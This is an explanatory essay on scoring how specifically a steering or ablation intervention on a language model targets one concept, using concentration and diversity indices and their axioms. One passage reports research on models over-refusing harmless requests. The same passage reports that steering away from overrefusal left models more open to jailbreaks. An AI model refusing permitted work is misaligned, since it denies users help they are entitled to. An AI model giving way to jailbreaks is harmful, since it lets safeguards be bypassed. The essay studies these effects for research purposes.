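# Measuring how specifically an intervention on a model targets one concept: concentration and diversity indices

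## Interventions, side effects and what concentration means

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal activations or weights. Researchers who study language models often add numbers to a model's activations or switch off one of its parts so that it writes more about some topic or refuses fewer requests. The one concept they mean to change is the target concept, but interventions usually change other things as well. An intervention's specificity is the degree to which it changes the target concept and nothing else. Comparing the specificity of two interventions requires a number for it, and concentration and diversity indices are natural candidates because they were built for similar tasks. Economists use concentration indices to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and ecologists use diversity indices to measure the variety of species in a meadow.

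### What researchers change inside a model

A language model takes in text as small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and these numbers are its activations. One can picture the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Many concepts seem to have a direction in that space: the further the point lies along the direction for "mentions a dog", the more strongly the model represents dogs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activations as a weighted sum,

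h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where w_i is the direction of concept i and f_i is how strongly that concept is present. A space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions. When a network represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and overlap is one source of side effects. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "wolf" both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.3. Adding 2 units along the dog direction then also raises a reading along the wolf direction by 0.6.

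A steering vector is a concept direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, write the new activation as h + αw, where h is the original activation, w is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A common way to find w is to run the model on texts that express the concept and texts that do not, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other.

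Ablation switches off part of a model, for instance by holding one neuron at zero or at its average value. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Evidently, a neuron can detect a concept well but have little effect on what the model does with it.

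Since single neurons often respond to several concepts, many researchers work with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is trained separately to convert the model's activations into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher can steer with it or ablate it. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance, but the label "dog" that someone later gives a feature is a guess. The feature may be inactive on some texts about dogs because a more specific feature activates instead.

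A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether the text mentions a dog, from a model's activations without changing them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties can be predicted even from the activations of networks with random weights. Researchers can use probes to help score an intervention by comparing a probe's output before and after it.

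### Effect profiles and shares

Suppose a researcher adds a dog vector to a model and scores the model's text, with and without the vector, on ten concepts. The fixed set of ten is the concept list, and the ten changes in score are the effect profile. A change in any concept other than dog, the target, is an off-target effect. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Change in score | Share of total |
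|---|---|---|
| dog (target) | +2.40 | 0.60 |
| wolf | +0.40 | 0.10 |
| cat | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| walking | +0.20 | 0.05 |
| loyalty | +0.20 | 0.05 |
| horse | +0.12 | 0.03 |
| children | +0.08 | 0.02 |
| French | +0.08 | 0.02 |
| arithmetic | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| politeness | +0.04 | 0.01 |

A concept's share, p_j, is the size of its effect divided by the sum of all the effect sizes. Here the sizes add up to 4.0, so the share of "dog" is 2.4/4.0 = 0.60, and the off-target concepts account for the remaining 0.40. The shares do not show that talk of cats went down while talk of wolves went up, and they would be the same if every change were ten times smaller.

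Real profiles are longer and messier. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight models towards one behaviour at a time and had a separate model judge the resulting text on 67 behaviours. Each row of their results matrix is the effect profile for one steered behaviour. It contains the self-effect, which is the change in that behaviour, and the cross-effects on the other 66. Between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant cross-effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant cross-effect moved the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The profiles also differed a good deal. In Gemma-3-4B, one of Google's small open models, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while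 steering towards the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

### Concentration and diversity

A concentration index measures how unevenly a total is divided. It is higher for a market in which one firm makes 60% of the sales and nine small rivals make the rest than for one in which ten firms make 10% each. The best known is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 when one firm makes all the sales and 0.10 when ten firms have equal shares. For the shares in the dog table, it is about 0.39.

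Ecologists summarize the same kind of list with a diversity index, which is higher when the shares are more even. A meadow with ten equally common species scores higher than a meadow with ten species where one grass makes up 60% of the plants. One such index is the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index. For the uneven meadow it is 1/0.39, or about 2.6, so that meadow is as diverse as one with 2.6 equally common species. This index is one of the Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to small shares. In the dog table, the same value means that the vector's effect is as concentrated as if it had fallen equally on 2.6 concepts. Because each index is the reciprocal of the other, they always rank a set of interventions in opposite orders.

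The counts of 36 and 9 from Ong and colleagues are plain species counts, the crudest diversity index. A barely detectable side effect adds as much to the count as a very large one. Ong and colleagues also used an effective number, but to estimate how many independent patterns lie behind their whole matrix. They found 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling the entries. So most side effects come in a few recurring groups, the largest of which trades elaboration against terseness.

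### Efficacy, specificity and concentration

A concentration index takes no account of which item is the large one. If the dog vector had put 0.60 of its effect on "wolf" and 0.10 on "dog", the Herfindahl index would still be 0.39, although the intervention would have failed at its job. It helps to keep apart three questions that a single score easily runs together:

- Did the target concept change? This is efficacy.
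- Did anything else change? This is the question that specificity adds.
- Does the change fall on few concepts or on many? This is concentration.

Goyal and Daumé show that an intervention can be effective without being specific. They studied overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, such as one for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. All the steering methods they tested reduced overrefusal, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests. But the steered models became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An evaluator who tested only general abilities and refusal of harmful requests would have called these interventions specific, so a claim of specificity covers only the side effects that were tested.

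Specificity is also of little use without efficacy. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) tested interventions on BERT, an older language model, as it filled in a missing verb. The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the sentence's subject (singular or plural) and were meant to leave unchanged the number of another noun just before the gap. Independent probes read both properties. Completeness, the paper's term for efficacy, is how close the probe's prediction for the targeted property is to the intended result. Selectivity is how close the predictions for other properties are to what they were before the intervention. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, so the paper combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low whenever either score is low. With completeness 0.02 and selectivity 1, the ordinary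 average is 0.51 and the harmonic mean is 0.04.

Even this combined score does not measure how concentrated the side effects are, because Canby and colleagues average selectivity over the non-targeted concepts when there are several. With nine such concepts, an average of 0.9 can come from all nine scoring 0.9, or from eight untouched concepts scoring 1 and one scoring 0.1. The average does not distinguish these cases, which matters to someone worried about a single badly damaged ability.

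Concentration doesn't measure how strong an intervention was, although strength affects both efficacy and side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model and found that efficacy and side effects generally rise together as steering gets stronger. No method that steers activations beat a simple prompting baseline on efficacy without also causing more side effects overall. The paper measures side effects as losses in fluency, task performance, safety and reliability, rather than as changes in a list of concepts, but the lesson also applies to concept profiles. If every effect in a profile grows in proportion to the strength, doubling the strength doubles each effect and leaves its share of the total unchanged. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from linear growth within the range of strengths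 they used. A concentration index would therefore give much the same score to the same vector at low and high strength, even though the model changes far more at high strength. An intervention with no effect has no shares, because its total is zero. If measurement noise makes the total slightly positive, the shares reflect that noise.

### Two senses of a specific cause

Philosophers of biology found a related ambiguity in the word "specific". In James Woodward's account of causation, C causes E if some intervention on C would change E, given suitable background conditions. This definition separates causes from everything else but does not rank them. Striking a match and the oxygen in the room both count as causes of the flame. In 2010 Woodward described several features that make some causal relations more useful than others, including specificity, which he used in two senses.

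In the one-to-one sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect and that effect has no other cause. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, repeats Woodward's example of smoking, which is not a specific cause of lung cancer in this sense because smoking has many other effects and lung cancer has other causes, such as asbestos. In the other sense, which Woodward traced to the philosopher David Lewis, a cause is specific if it gives fine control over its effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense because its many positions bring in many different stations, whereas the power switch only turns the sound on and off.

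Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure from information theory. It starts from entropy, H, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their measure is the mutual information between the cause and the effect when an investigator sets the cause:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

The hat marks the variable that the investigator sets, and H(E | Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once that variable's value is known. Bourrat gives the example of a radio with an eight-position dial, all positions equally likely, and a switch that is on half the time. The radio is silent with probability 1/2 and plays each of eight stations with probability 1/16, so the sound has an entropy of 2.5 bits. Knowing only the switch setting leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the switch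 has 1 bit of mutual information with the sound. Knowing only the dial position leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, about whether the radio is on, so the dial has 1.5 bits of mutual information with the sound. These figures depend on how often each setting occurs. More generally, Griffiths and colleagues point out that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states.

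Bourrat's reply is that mutual information measures control and leaves the one-to-one sense out. A cause with two states and exactly one effect for each has a mutual information of 1 bit, but so does the radio switch, whose "on" state goes with eight different sounds. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, he proposes adding up the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

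VI(E; Ĉ) = H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E).

This is zero when each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect and vice versa. It is 1.5 bits for the switch and 2.5 for the dial. To compare causes with different numbers of states, Bourrat divides it by the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about cause and effect together, and gets 0.60 for the switch and 0.625 for the dial. The switch is slightly closer to one-to-one, although the dial gives more control. With sixteen positions, the dial is closer, at 0.60 compared with 0.67 for the switch.

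Steering has both aspects. By adjusting the strength α, a researcher may be able to set the amount of dog talk very finely while nine other concepts change with it. Such a vector gives good control over its target but is a poor one-to-one cause. From here on, "specificity" refers to only half of the one-to-one sense, namely whether an intervention has a single effect, even if other interventions can produce the same effect. The formulas from Griffiths and colleagues and from Bourrat do not transfer directly, because they compare the states of one cause with the states of one effect, whereas an effect profile covers many separate effects.

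Counting effects may still not capture what people mean by a specific cause. Blanchard (2022), in *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, argues that epidemiologists also look at how varied the outcomes are, and that Woodward's one-to-one notion leaves this out. For example, one dog vector might have side effects on wolves, cats and horses, while another has side effects of the same size on French, arithmetic and politeness. Most people would call the first vector more specific because its side effects are all on animals. But the shares are the same for both vectors, so any index that uses only the shares gives them the same score.

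## Measuring an intervention's effects across a list of concepts

The dog table uses invented effects. To measure effects in a real model, a researcher must decide which concepts to score, how to score them, how strongly to intervene, how to treat decreases, and how to turn the effects into shares. Each decision can substantially change the shares even though the intervention stays the same.

### The concept list and the prompts

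The profile omits side effects on concepts outside the list, so a short list tends to make an intervention look specific. Ong and colleagues fixed their list of 67 behaviours in advance and did not drop any to fit the results. The behaviours fall into seven groups: core assistant behaviour, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. They range from the use of analogies to strictness in refusing requests. In these data, the similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so scoring only the concepts whose directions resemble the steering vector would save work but could miss side effects on other concepts.

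The choice of concepts on the list matters as much as their number. A dog vector will probably look less specific when the other nine concepts are animals than when they are school subjects. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions measured on the same list.

The prompts matter too, because a change in a behaviour shows up only on prompts where the behaviour could appear. Harmless questions about the weather, for example, won't reveal that a model has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Ong and colleagues wrote six sets of 16 prompts, each meant to give some of the behaviours a chance to appear without naming them. "Book me a flight" leaves out details that a careful assistant would ask about. In another prompt, someone who claims to be testing a client's security asks how a certain kind of password attack works, which a model might refuse to explain.

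Each steering vector came from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. A vector qualified for the specificity measurement only if steering with it moved the score for its own behaviour in the intended direction. Of the 67 vectors, 52 qualified in each of the two Gemma models and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Behaviours whose vectors didn't qualify stayed on the list as possible side effects.

### The readout

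A readout is a procedure that turns a model's activations or text into a score for each concept. Common readouts include judge models, probes, downstream features and word probabilities.

Ong and colleagues gave their judge model, Gemma-4-31B, a definition of the behaviour, the prompt, the response and, for nearly all behaviours, a scale from 1 to 4 with an example at each level. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, instead of using the judge's single written rating. If the judge puts 70% on a 2 and 30% on a 3, the score is 2.3, so the score can reflect small changes in the text.

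A second judge from another model family re-scored a subset and ranked it in nearly the same order as the first judge, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical order). The first judge's agreement with people is less certain. One of the paper's authors rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the preset criterion of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

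Ong and colleagues treat the scores as rankings and do not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Calculating each concept's share of the total change requires more than rankings, because the total adds a change in empathy to a change in code explanation as if both were measured in the same unit. One remedy is to divide each change by the standard deviation of that concept's score without steering, but a concept that hardly varies in ordinary text can then show a large effect after a trivial change.

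A probe reads the activations directly and costs much less to run than a judge, but the two may disagree. Ong and colleagues trained a probe for each behaviour on unsteered text, steered the model, and applied the probes to the resulting change in activations. The probes' profiles had an average rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.45 with the judge's, although noise in the judge's profiles would have allowed about 0.83 to 0.91. Refitting the probes on steered data raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70 for vectors left out of the fitting. The activations evidently contained much of the information needed to predict the judge's profiles, but probes trained on unsteered text missed it.

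Sparse autoencoder features at a later layer provide a readout that requires nobody to name the concepts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models, from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1-8B, by adding the feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Duan then counted how many features on a fixed downstream panel moved by more than 0.05, and divided the count by the size of the change in the model's logits, which are its raw scores for every possible next token:

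collateral per unit of effect = (average number of features moved by more than 0.05) / (average size of the logit change).

In a group of GPT-2-small features that Duan had predicted would steer cleanly, an average of 12.1 downstream features moved and the logit change had a size of 3.52, for a ratio of about 3.5. In a group Duan had predicted would be messy, the figures were 15.1 and 3.80, for a ratio of about 4.0. Duan's ratio measures something different from an effect profile because it counts every feature that moves, including any that represent the intended concept, and counts a feature that moves by 0.06 as much as one that moves by 6.

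The ratio is also hard to compare between models. The features that Duan predicted to be clean in Pythia-70M, another small model, moved about 26 downstream features, twice as many as in GPT-2-small. But their ratio was only 0.68, because the logit changes were more than ten times as large.

Duan's other measure, stability, measures whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. It is the average cosine between the logit change in one passage and the mean logit change over all passages, so it equals 1 if the feature always changes the logits in the same direction. In a version that ignores the cosine's sign, the groups of features Duan compared scored between 0.80 and 0.88 in Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. When stability is that low, an average profile may describe hardly any individual passage well.

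Word probabilities are the most direct measure of what a model is about to write. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, treat a concept as a set of words and average the changes in their probabilities. For joy, the set might include "happiness" and "laughter". This method picks up changes too small to appear in sampled text. If steering raises a word's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, a researcher who samples the next word 100 times will probably never see it. But many concepts don't match a well-defined set of words, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely do.

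### Checking the readout with real content

If a profile shows effects on many concepts, either the intervention or the readout may be unspecific. To help tell these apart, a researcher can run a positive control by adding real content about one concept to a text and checking whether the readout responds mainly to that concept.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, ran such a control for mathematical concepts like "ring" and "metric space" in two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Gangloff fed the steered text back through the unsteered model and measured how far the model's activations lay along each of 136 concept vectors, compared with text written without steering. At the two intensities reported, near the top of the usable range, the steered concept's median rank was only 17th to 45th of 136.

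Part of this poor specificity came from the readout rather than the steering. Gangloff also inserted one, two or four real sentences about a concept, none of which named it, into unsteered text. In answers to simple prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", a judge model detected even one such sentence and did not flag sentences about unrelated concepts. In the readout, however, the inserted concept ranked only 44th to 86th, lower than steered concepts had ranked. Some spread is expected because a sentence about rings is also about sets and operations.

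The readout also detected changes that the judge could not find in the text. Steering moved the concept's readout by 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for inserting one sentence about the concept. Yet in 95 to 98% of comparisons, the judge rated the steered and unsteered texts as equally about the concept. A profile based on activations alone would have shown a larger effect for steering than for the inserted sentence.

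A positive control also provides a standard for judging the target's share. Suppose real text about dogs gives "dog" a share of 0.65 on some readout. A steering vector with a share of 0.60 is then nearly as specific as the readout can show, so the remaining 0.40 is not all due to the vector.

### How strongly to intervene

The profile is mostly noise if the intervention is too weak, and it describes incoherent text if the intervention is too strong. Ong and colleagues therefore first looked for the widest range of strengths at which each vector left the text coherent. They allowed perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, to rise by at most 20% and ruled out highly repetitive text.

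Within that range they chose five evenly spaced strengths and generated four responses at each, which made 20 responses per prompt and about 128,000 per model. For every prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. The average slope over the 96 prompts, M_ij, is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j per unit of strength. The effect they report is the slope times the width of the range, w_i:

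Δ_ij = w_i M_ij.

For example, a slope of 2.5 points per unit over a range 0.08 wide gives an effect of 0.2 points on the judge's scale. Ong and colleagues call the matrix of these effects, for every steered behaviour i and every measured behaviour j, the cross-effect matrix.

The choice between slopes and total changes can alter which vector looks worse. In Gemma-3-12B, vectors with a maximum strength of 0.02 had a median side effect of 5.03 per unit of strength, and those with a maximum of 0.06 had 2.24, so the first group looks more than twice as disruptive. Multiplying by the maximum strengths gives total changes of about 0.10 and 0.13, which reverses the order. Slopes are the better guide when every vector will be used at the same strength, and total changes are better when each will be used at its maximum. Within a single profile, the shares are the same either way, because every effect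 is multiplied by the same w_i.

The shares do depend on the intervention's strength once effects stop growing in proportion to it. In a simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as steering gets stronger, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, and that words outside the target concept peak earlier. They also observed this rise and fall in real language models. They proved that for small strengths, the loss in the model's general ability to predict text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly doubles the intended effect but quadruples this loss.

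At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Gangloff found that strong steering also made the readout meaningless. Subtracting a concept's vector at high intensity raised that concept's readout by at least 28 standard deviations, raised the other concepts' readouts too, and made the text incoherent.

Measuring an intervention at only one strength can mislead, even within the usable range. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the effect of steering on a model working as an agent with its effect on the same model in a chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In one case with Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from about 10 down to 0.84. Someone who tested only one strength could therefore have concluded either that agents respond more strongly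 than chatbots or that they respond less strongly.

Pinto recommends comparing the whole curves instead, for example by the strength at which each reaches half of its maximum effect. For Gemma-3-12B, the agent reached that point at 62% of the strength the chat needed.

Dividing by the size of the effect doesn't remove the problem either. Duan retested the GPT-2-small features at three strengths. When the strength doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, the clean group's collateral per unit of effect rose from 0.76 to 1.71. The fixed cutoff is one likely reason. A downstream feature that moves by 0.03 at one strength and 0.06 at twice that strength goes from not counting to counting in full, while the logit change only doubles. At a strength of 2.0, the clean features no longer had significantly less collateral per unit of effect than the messy ones.

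Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the intervention's strength in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then chooses the strength below it that gives the most of the target concept within a fixed limit on lost prediction quality. For a specificity score, it seems wise to report the profile at several strengths in that range so that readers can see whether the shares change with strength.

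### Increases and decreases

An effect profile contains increases and decreases, but shares can't be negative. Dividing each signed effect by the signed total doesn't work, because increases and decreases cancel and the total may be close to zero. Researchers can instead use absolute values, squares, or positive parts (keeping the increases and setting the decreases to zero). The results for the dog vector, whose effects included +2.40 on "dog", +0.40 on "wolf" and −0.40 on "cat", are as follows.

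| Concept | Absolute values | Squares | Positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (target) | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| wolf | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| cat | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| the other seven | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Absolute values discard the direction of each change, which often matters. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. They found such opposite effects in 18 to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other.

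Squaring the effects also removes their direction, and it gives small effects very little weight. A concept with a tenth of the target's effect contributes only a hundredth as much to the total. This suits a researcher who is worried about one large side effect, but it makes many small ones hard to detect.

Keeping only the positive part of each effect discards every loss. If steering weakens a model's ability to recognize harmful requests, the most important side effect in the profile may count as zero. The result also depends on how concepts are worded, because a vector that makes a model ruder has a positive effect on "rudeness" and a negative one on "politeness". Absolute values avoid both problems and weight effects in proportion to their size, so they are a reasonable default if the researcher also publishes the signed profile.

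The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If a vector raises a behaviour by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, the average effect is zero. Taking the absolute value for each prompt before averaging would give 0.5, but it would also make random variation in each prompt look like an effect.

### From effects to shares: noise and thresholds

Shares don't show how large the intervention's effects were, so a table of shares should also give the target's effect in its original units. The share for "dog" could still be 0.60 if "dog" had changed by only 0.008 points, about as much as Ong and colleagues' scores changed when they steered in a random direction (0.007).

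Noise distorts the shares even when the target's effect is large. Suppose that an intervention is perfectly specific: it changes the target by 1.0 and leaves the other 66 behaviours alone. The researcher measures each of those 66 with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05. The errors average zero, but their absolute values do not. For normally distributed errors, the average absolute value is 0.05 × √(2/π), or about 0.04. The 66 behaviours therefore contribute about 66 × 0.04 = 2.63 to the total, and the target's expected share is close to

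1 / (1 + 2.63) ≈ 0.28.

The true share is 1. The Herfindahl index of a typical profile of this kind is about 0.09, the same as for an effect spread equally over 11 concepts. The distortion grows with the length of the list. With the same error, the target's share would be about 0.74 on a list of 10 concepts and 0.02 on a list of 1,000. Shares computed from squared effects are much less distorted, and the target's share is then about 0.86 on the list of 67.

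Ong and colleagues deal with noise by a significance test. They divide each average slope by its standard error,

t_ij = M_ij / (σ_ij / √P),

where σ_ij is the standard deviation of the slopes for the separate prompts and P is the number of prompts. Because they test over 3,000 pairs per model, some would pass an ordinary test by chance. They therefore use a false-discovery correction, which keeps the expected proportion of false positives among the accepted effects below 5%, and set every effect that fails to zero. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 side effects passed, so about 56 could be false.

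The surviving pattern was fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues computed the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73, 0.84 and 0.86 in the three models, and the halves agreed on the sign of at least 99% of the largest effects. Finer detail was less reliable. In Gemma-3-4B, the differences in a side effect from one set of prompts to another had a correlation of only 0.28 between halves. The control with random directions covered only six entries and one random seed, but its effects were tiny even though Ong and colleagues ran it at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This suggests that the side effects come from the particular vectors and not from disturbing the activations in general.

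Thresholds delete real side effects that are too small to detect, which is the opposite fault to that of raw absolute values. The smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. If a vector had a real effect of 0.05 points on each of 66 other behaviours, those effects would total 3.3 points, and the threshold would remove most of that from the matrix.

Both errors show up in a comparison of two interventions that each change their target by 1.0. One is the perfectly specific intervention, and the other has 66 real side effects of 0.04 each. The measurement error is again 0.05, and the threshold sets every effect smaller than 0.15 to zero.

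| Intervention | True target share | Expected share, no threshold | Expected share, threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side effects | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 66 side effects of 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

Both interventions look unspecific without the threshold and specific with it. The gap between them is not close to the true gap of 0.73 in either column.

If the prompts are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, so using four times as many halves it to 0.025. The specific intervention's share without a threshold then rises from 0.28 to 0.43. A researcher who cannot run more prompts can at least report the share both with and without the threshold. If the share is high with the threshold and low without it, as in both rows of the table, the data are not enough to tell whether the intervention has many small side effects or none.

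Squared effects are easy to correct for measurement error, because an error with standard deviation s adds s² to the expected square of an effect, whatever the true effect is. The researcher can therefore subtract 66 × 0.05² = 0.165 from the off-target sum of squares. On average, this leaves the correct values of zero for the first intervention and 0.106 for the second. However, the resulting share for the second intervention is still about 0.90, because squaring gives its many small side effects little weight.

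## Which properties a specificity score should have

Many formulas can turn a list of shares into one number, and their results differ widely. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, calculated nine published concentration indices for a market in which one firm has 55% of the sales and nine others have 5% each. The results ranged from 0.14 to 0.70. To narrow the choice, researchers in economics, ecology and signal processing have proposed axioms, properties that an index should have for every possible list of shares. Some of the axioms are incompatible with each other, and an axiom that makes sense for firms may not make sense for concepts.

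### Axioms that most fields share

The economist Hugh Dalton set out principles for measuring income inequality in 1920. *Measures of Concentration* (Hall and Tideman, 1967) and *The Measurement of Concentration* (Hannah and Kay, 1977) each list desirable properties for measures of industrial concentration. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) applies four principles derived from Dalton and two newer ones to sparsity, the degree to which a few of the numbers in a signal hold most of its energy. In the formulas below, C(x₁, …, xₙ) is a concentration index calculated from the effect sizes of n concepts.

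**Symmetry.** Reordering the effects leaves C unchanged, so C(3, 1) = C(1, 3), whichever concept is the target. Hurley and Rickard assume this property, since all fifteen measures they compare have it.

**Scale invariance** means that multiplying every effect by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged: C(αx₁, …, αxₙ) = C(x₁, …, xₙ) for any α > 0. For example, effects of 3 and 1 get the same score as effects of 6 and 2. Any index calculated from shares has this property. Dalton thought that raising every income by the same proportion should reduce inequality, but later economists replaced his principle with invariance.

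**The transfer principle.** If x_i > x_j and δ is positive but less than half the gap between them, then

C(…, x_i − δ, …, x_j + δ, …) < C(…, x_i, …, x_j, …).

A specificity score should fall when part of a larger share moves to a smaller one, provided the larger share stays larger. Hurley and Rickard call this axiom Robin Hood. For example, moving 0.1 from the first share to the second in the profile (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which must therefore score lower. The Herfindahl index meets this requirement here, falling from 0.54 to 0.46.

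**Continuity.** If a sequence of profiles approaches x, their scores approach C(x). A count of affected concepts is not continuous. When the shares change from (1, 0) to (0.999, 0.001), the count jumps from 1 to 2, while the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index rises only from 1 to 1.002.

Hurley and Rickard prove that scale invariance and the transfer principle together imply two of their other criteria. The first is that concentration rises when one already dominant effect keeps growing, and the second is that it falls when every effect grows by the same amount. To illustrate the second, adding 1 to effects of 3 and 1 gives 4 and 2, or 2.67 and 1.33 after rescaling to the old total. Transferring 0.33 from the larger original effect to the smaller gives the same result.

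The transfer principle does not settle every comparison. Economists draw a concentration curve by ranking firms from largest to smallest and plotting the running total of their shares. *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms* (Latreille and Mackley) lists their seven criteria, the first of which is that a market whose curve lies everywhere above another's should count as more concentrated. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the index gives to large and small shares. So du Pisanie (2013), testing common indices on hypothetical markets, required a correct ranking only where the curves do not cross.

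The cumulative curves for the profiles (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) cross. The first profile's curve is higher after one concept (0.60 to 0.50) but lower after two (0.80 to 0.95). The first profile is more concentrated when measured by the largest share, but the second is more concentrated when measured by the Herfindahl index (0.455 to 0.44).

### Adding unaffected concepts and copying the list

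Suppose a researcher extends the concept list with concepts that the intervention leaves alone. In work on industrial concentration, the score should stay the same:

C(x₁, …, xₙ, 0) = C(x₁, …, xₙ).

Adding a firm with no sales does not change how concentrated a market is. Hurley and Rickard instead want the score to rise when a zero is added. They call this criterion Babies, because newborns with no money make a population's wealth more unequal.

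They also want the score to stay the same when the list of all n effects, x, is repeated, so that C(x, x) = C(x). This criterion, called Cloning, comes from Dalton. For example, if two countries have identical income distributions, the two together are exactly as unequal as either one alone.

The Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, is the only one of Hurley and Rickard's fifteen measures that meets all six of their criteria. It and the Herfindahl index respond differently to both changes:

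| Effects | Gini index | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying cloning, scale invariance and the transfer principle must rise when zeros are added, so no measure can have all three properties and also ignore added zeros.

1. Write the list three times: 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. By Cloning, the score is unchanged.
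2. Divide the last copy's effects between the other two copies, which gives 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0. Every step moves effect to a concept that already has at least as much, so the score rises.
3. Multiply everything by 2/3, which gives 3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0. By scale invariance, the score is unchanged.
4. The result is two copies of 3, 1, 0. By Cloning, 3, 1, 0 must therefore have a higher score than 3, 1.

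Conversely, if an index ignores unaffected concepts and obeys the transfer principle, copying the list of shares must lower its concentration score. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, adding two unaffected concepts leaves the score unchanged. Moving half of each share to a different new concept then gives two copies of the original list at half size. This move must lower the score because it shifts effect from more affected concepts to less affected ones.

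Economists have long known that concentration differs from inequality because it also depends on the number of firms. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, report that Albert Hirschman, a co-inventor of the Herfindahl index, wanted an axiom about new firms for this reason. Without it, a market of two equal firms would be as concentrated as one of 100 equal firms.

The replication principle fixes how far the score must change. For an effective number D, writing out the list k times multiplies the score by k:

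D(x, x, …, x) = k D(x).

The equivalent rule for a concentration index is that repeating a list k times divides the score by k. For example, repeating the list 3, 1 to get 3, 1, 3, 1 halves the Herfindahl index, so its reciprocal, the effective number, doubles from 1.6 to 3.2.

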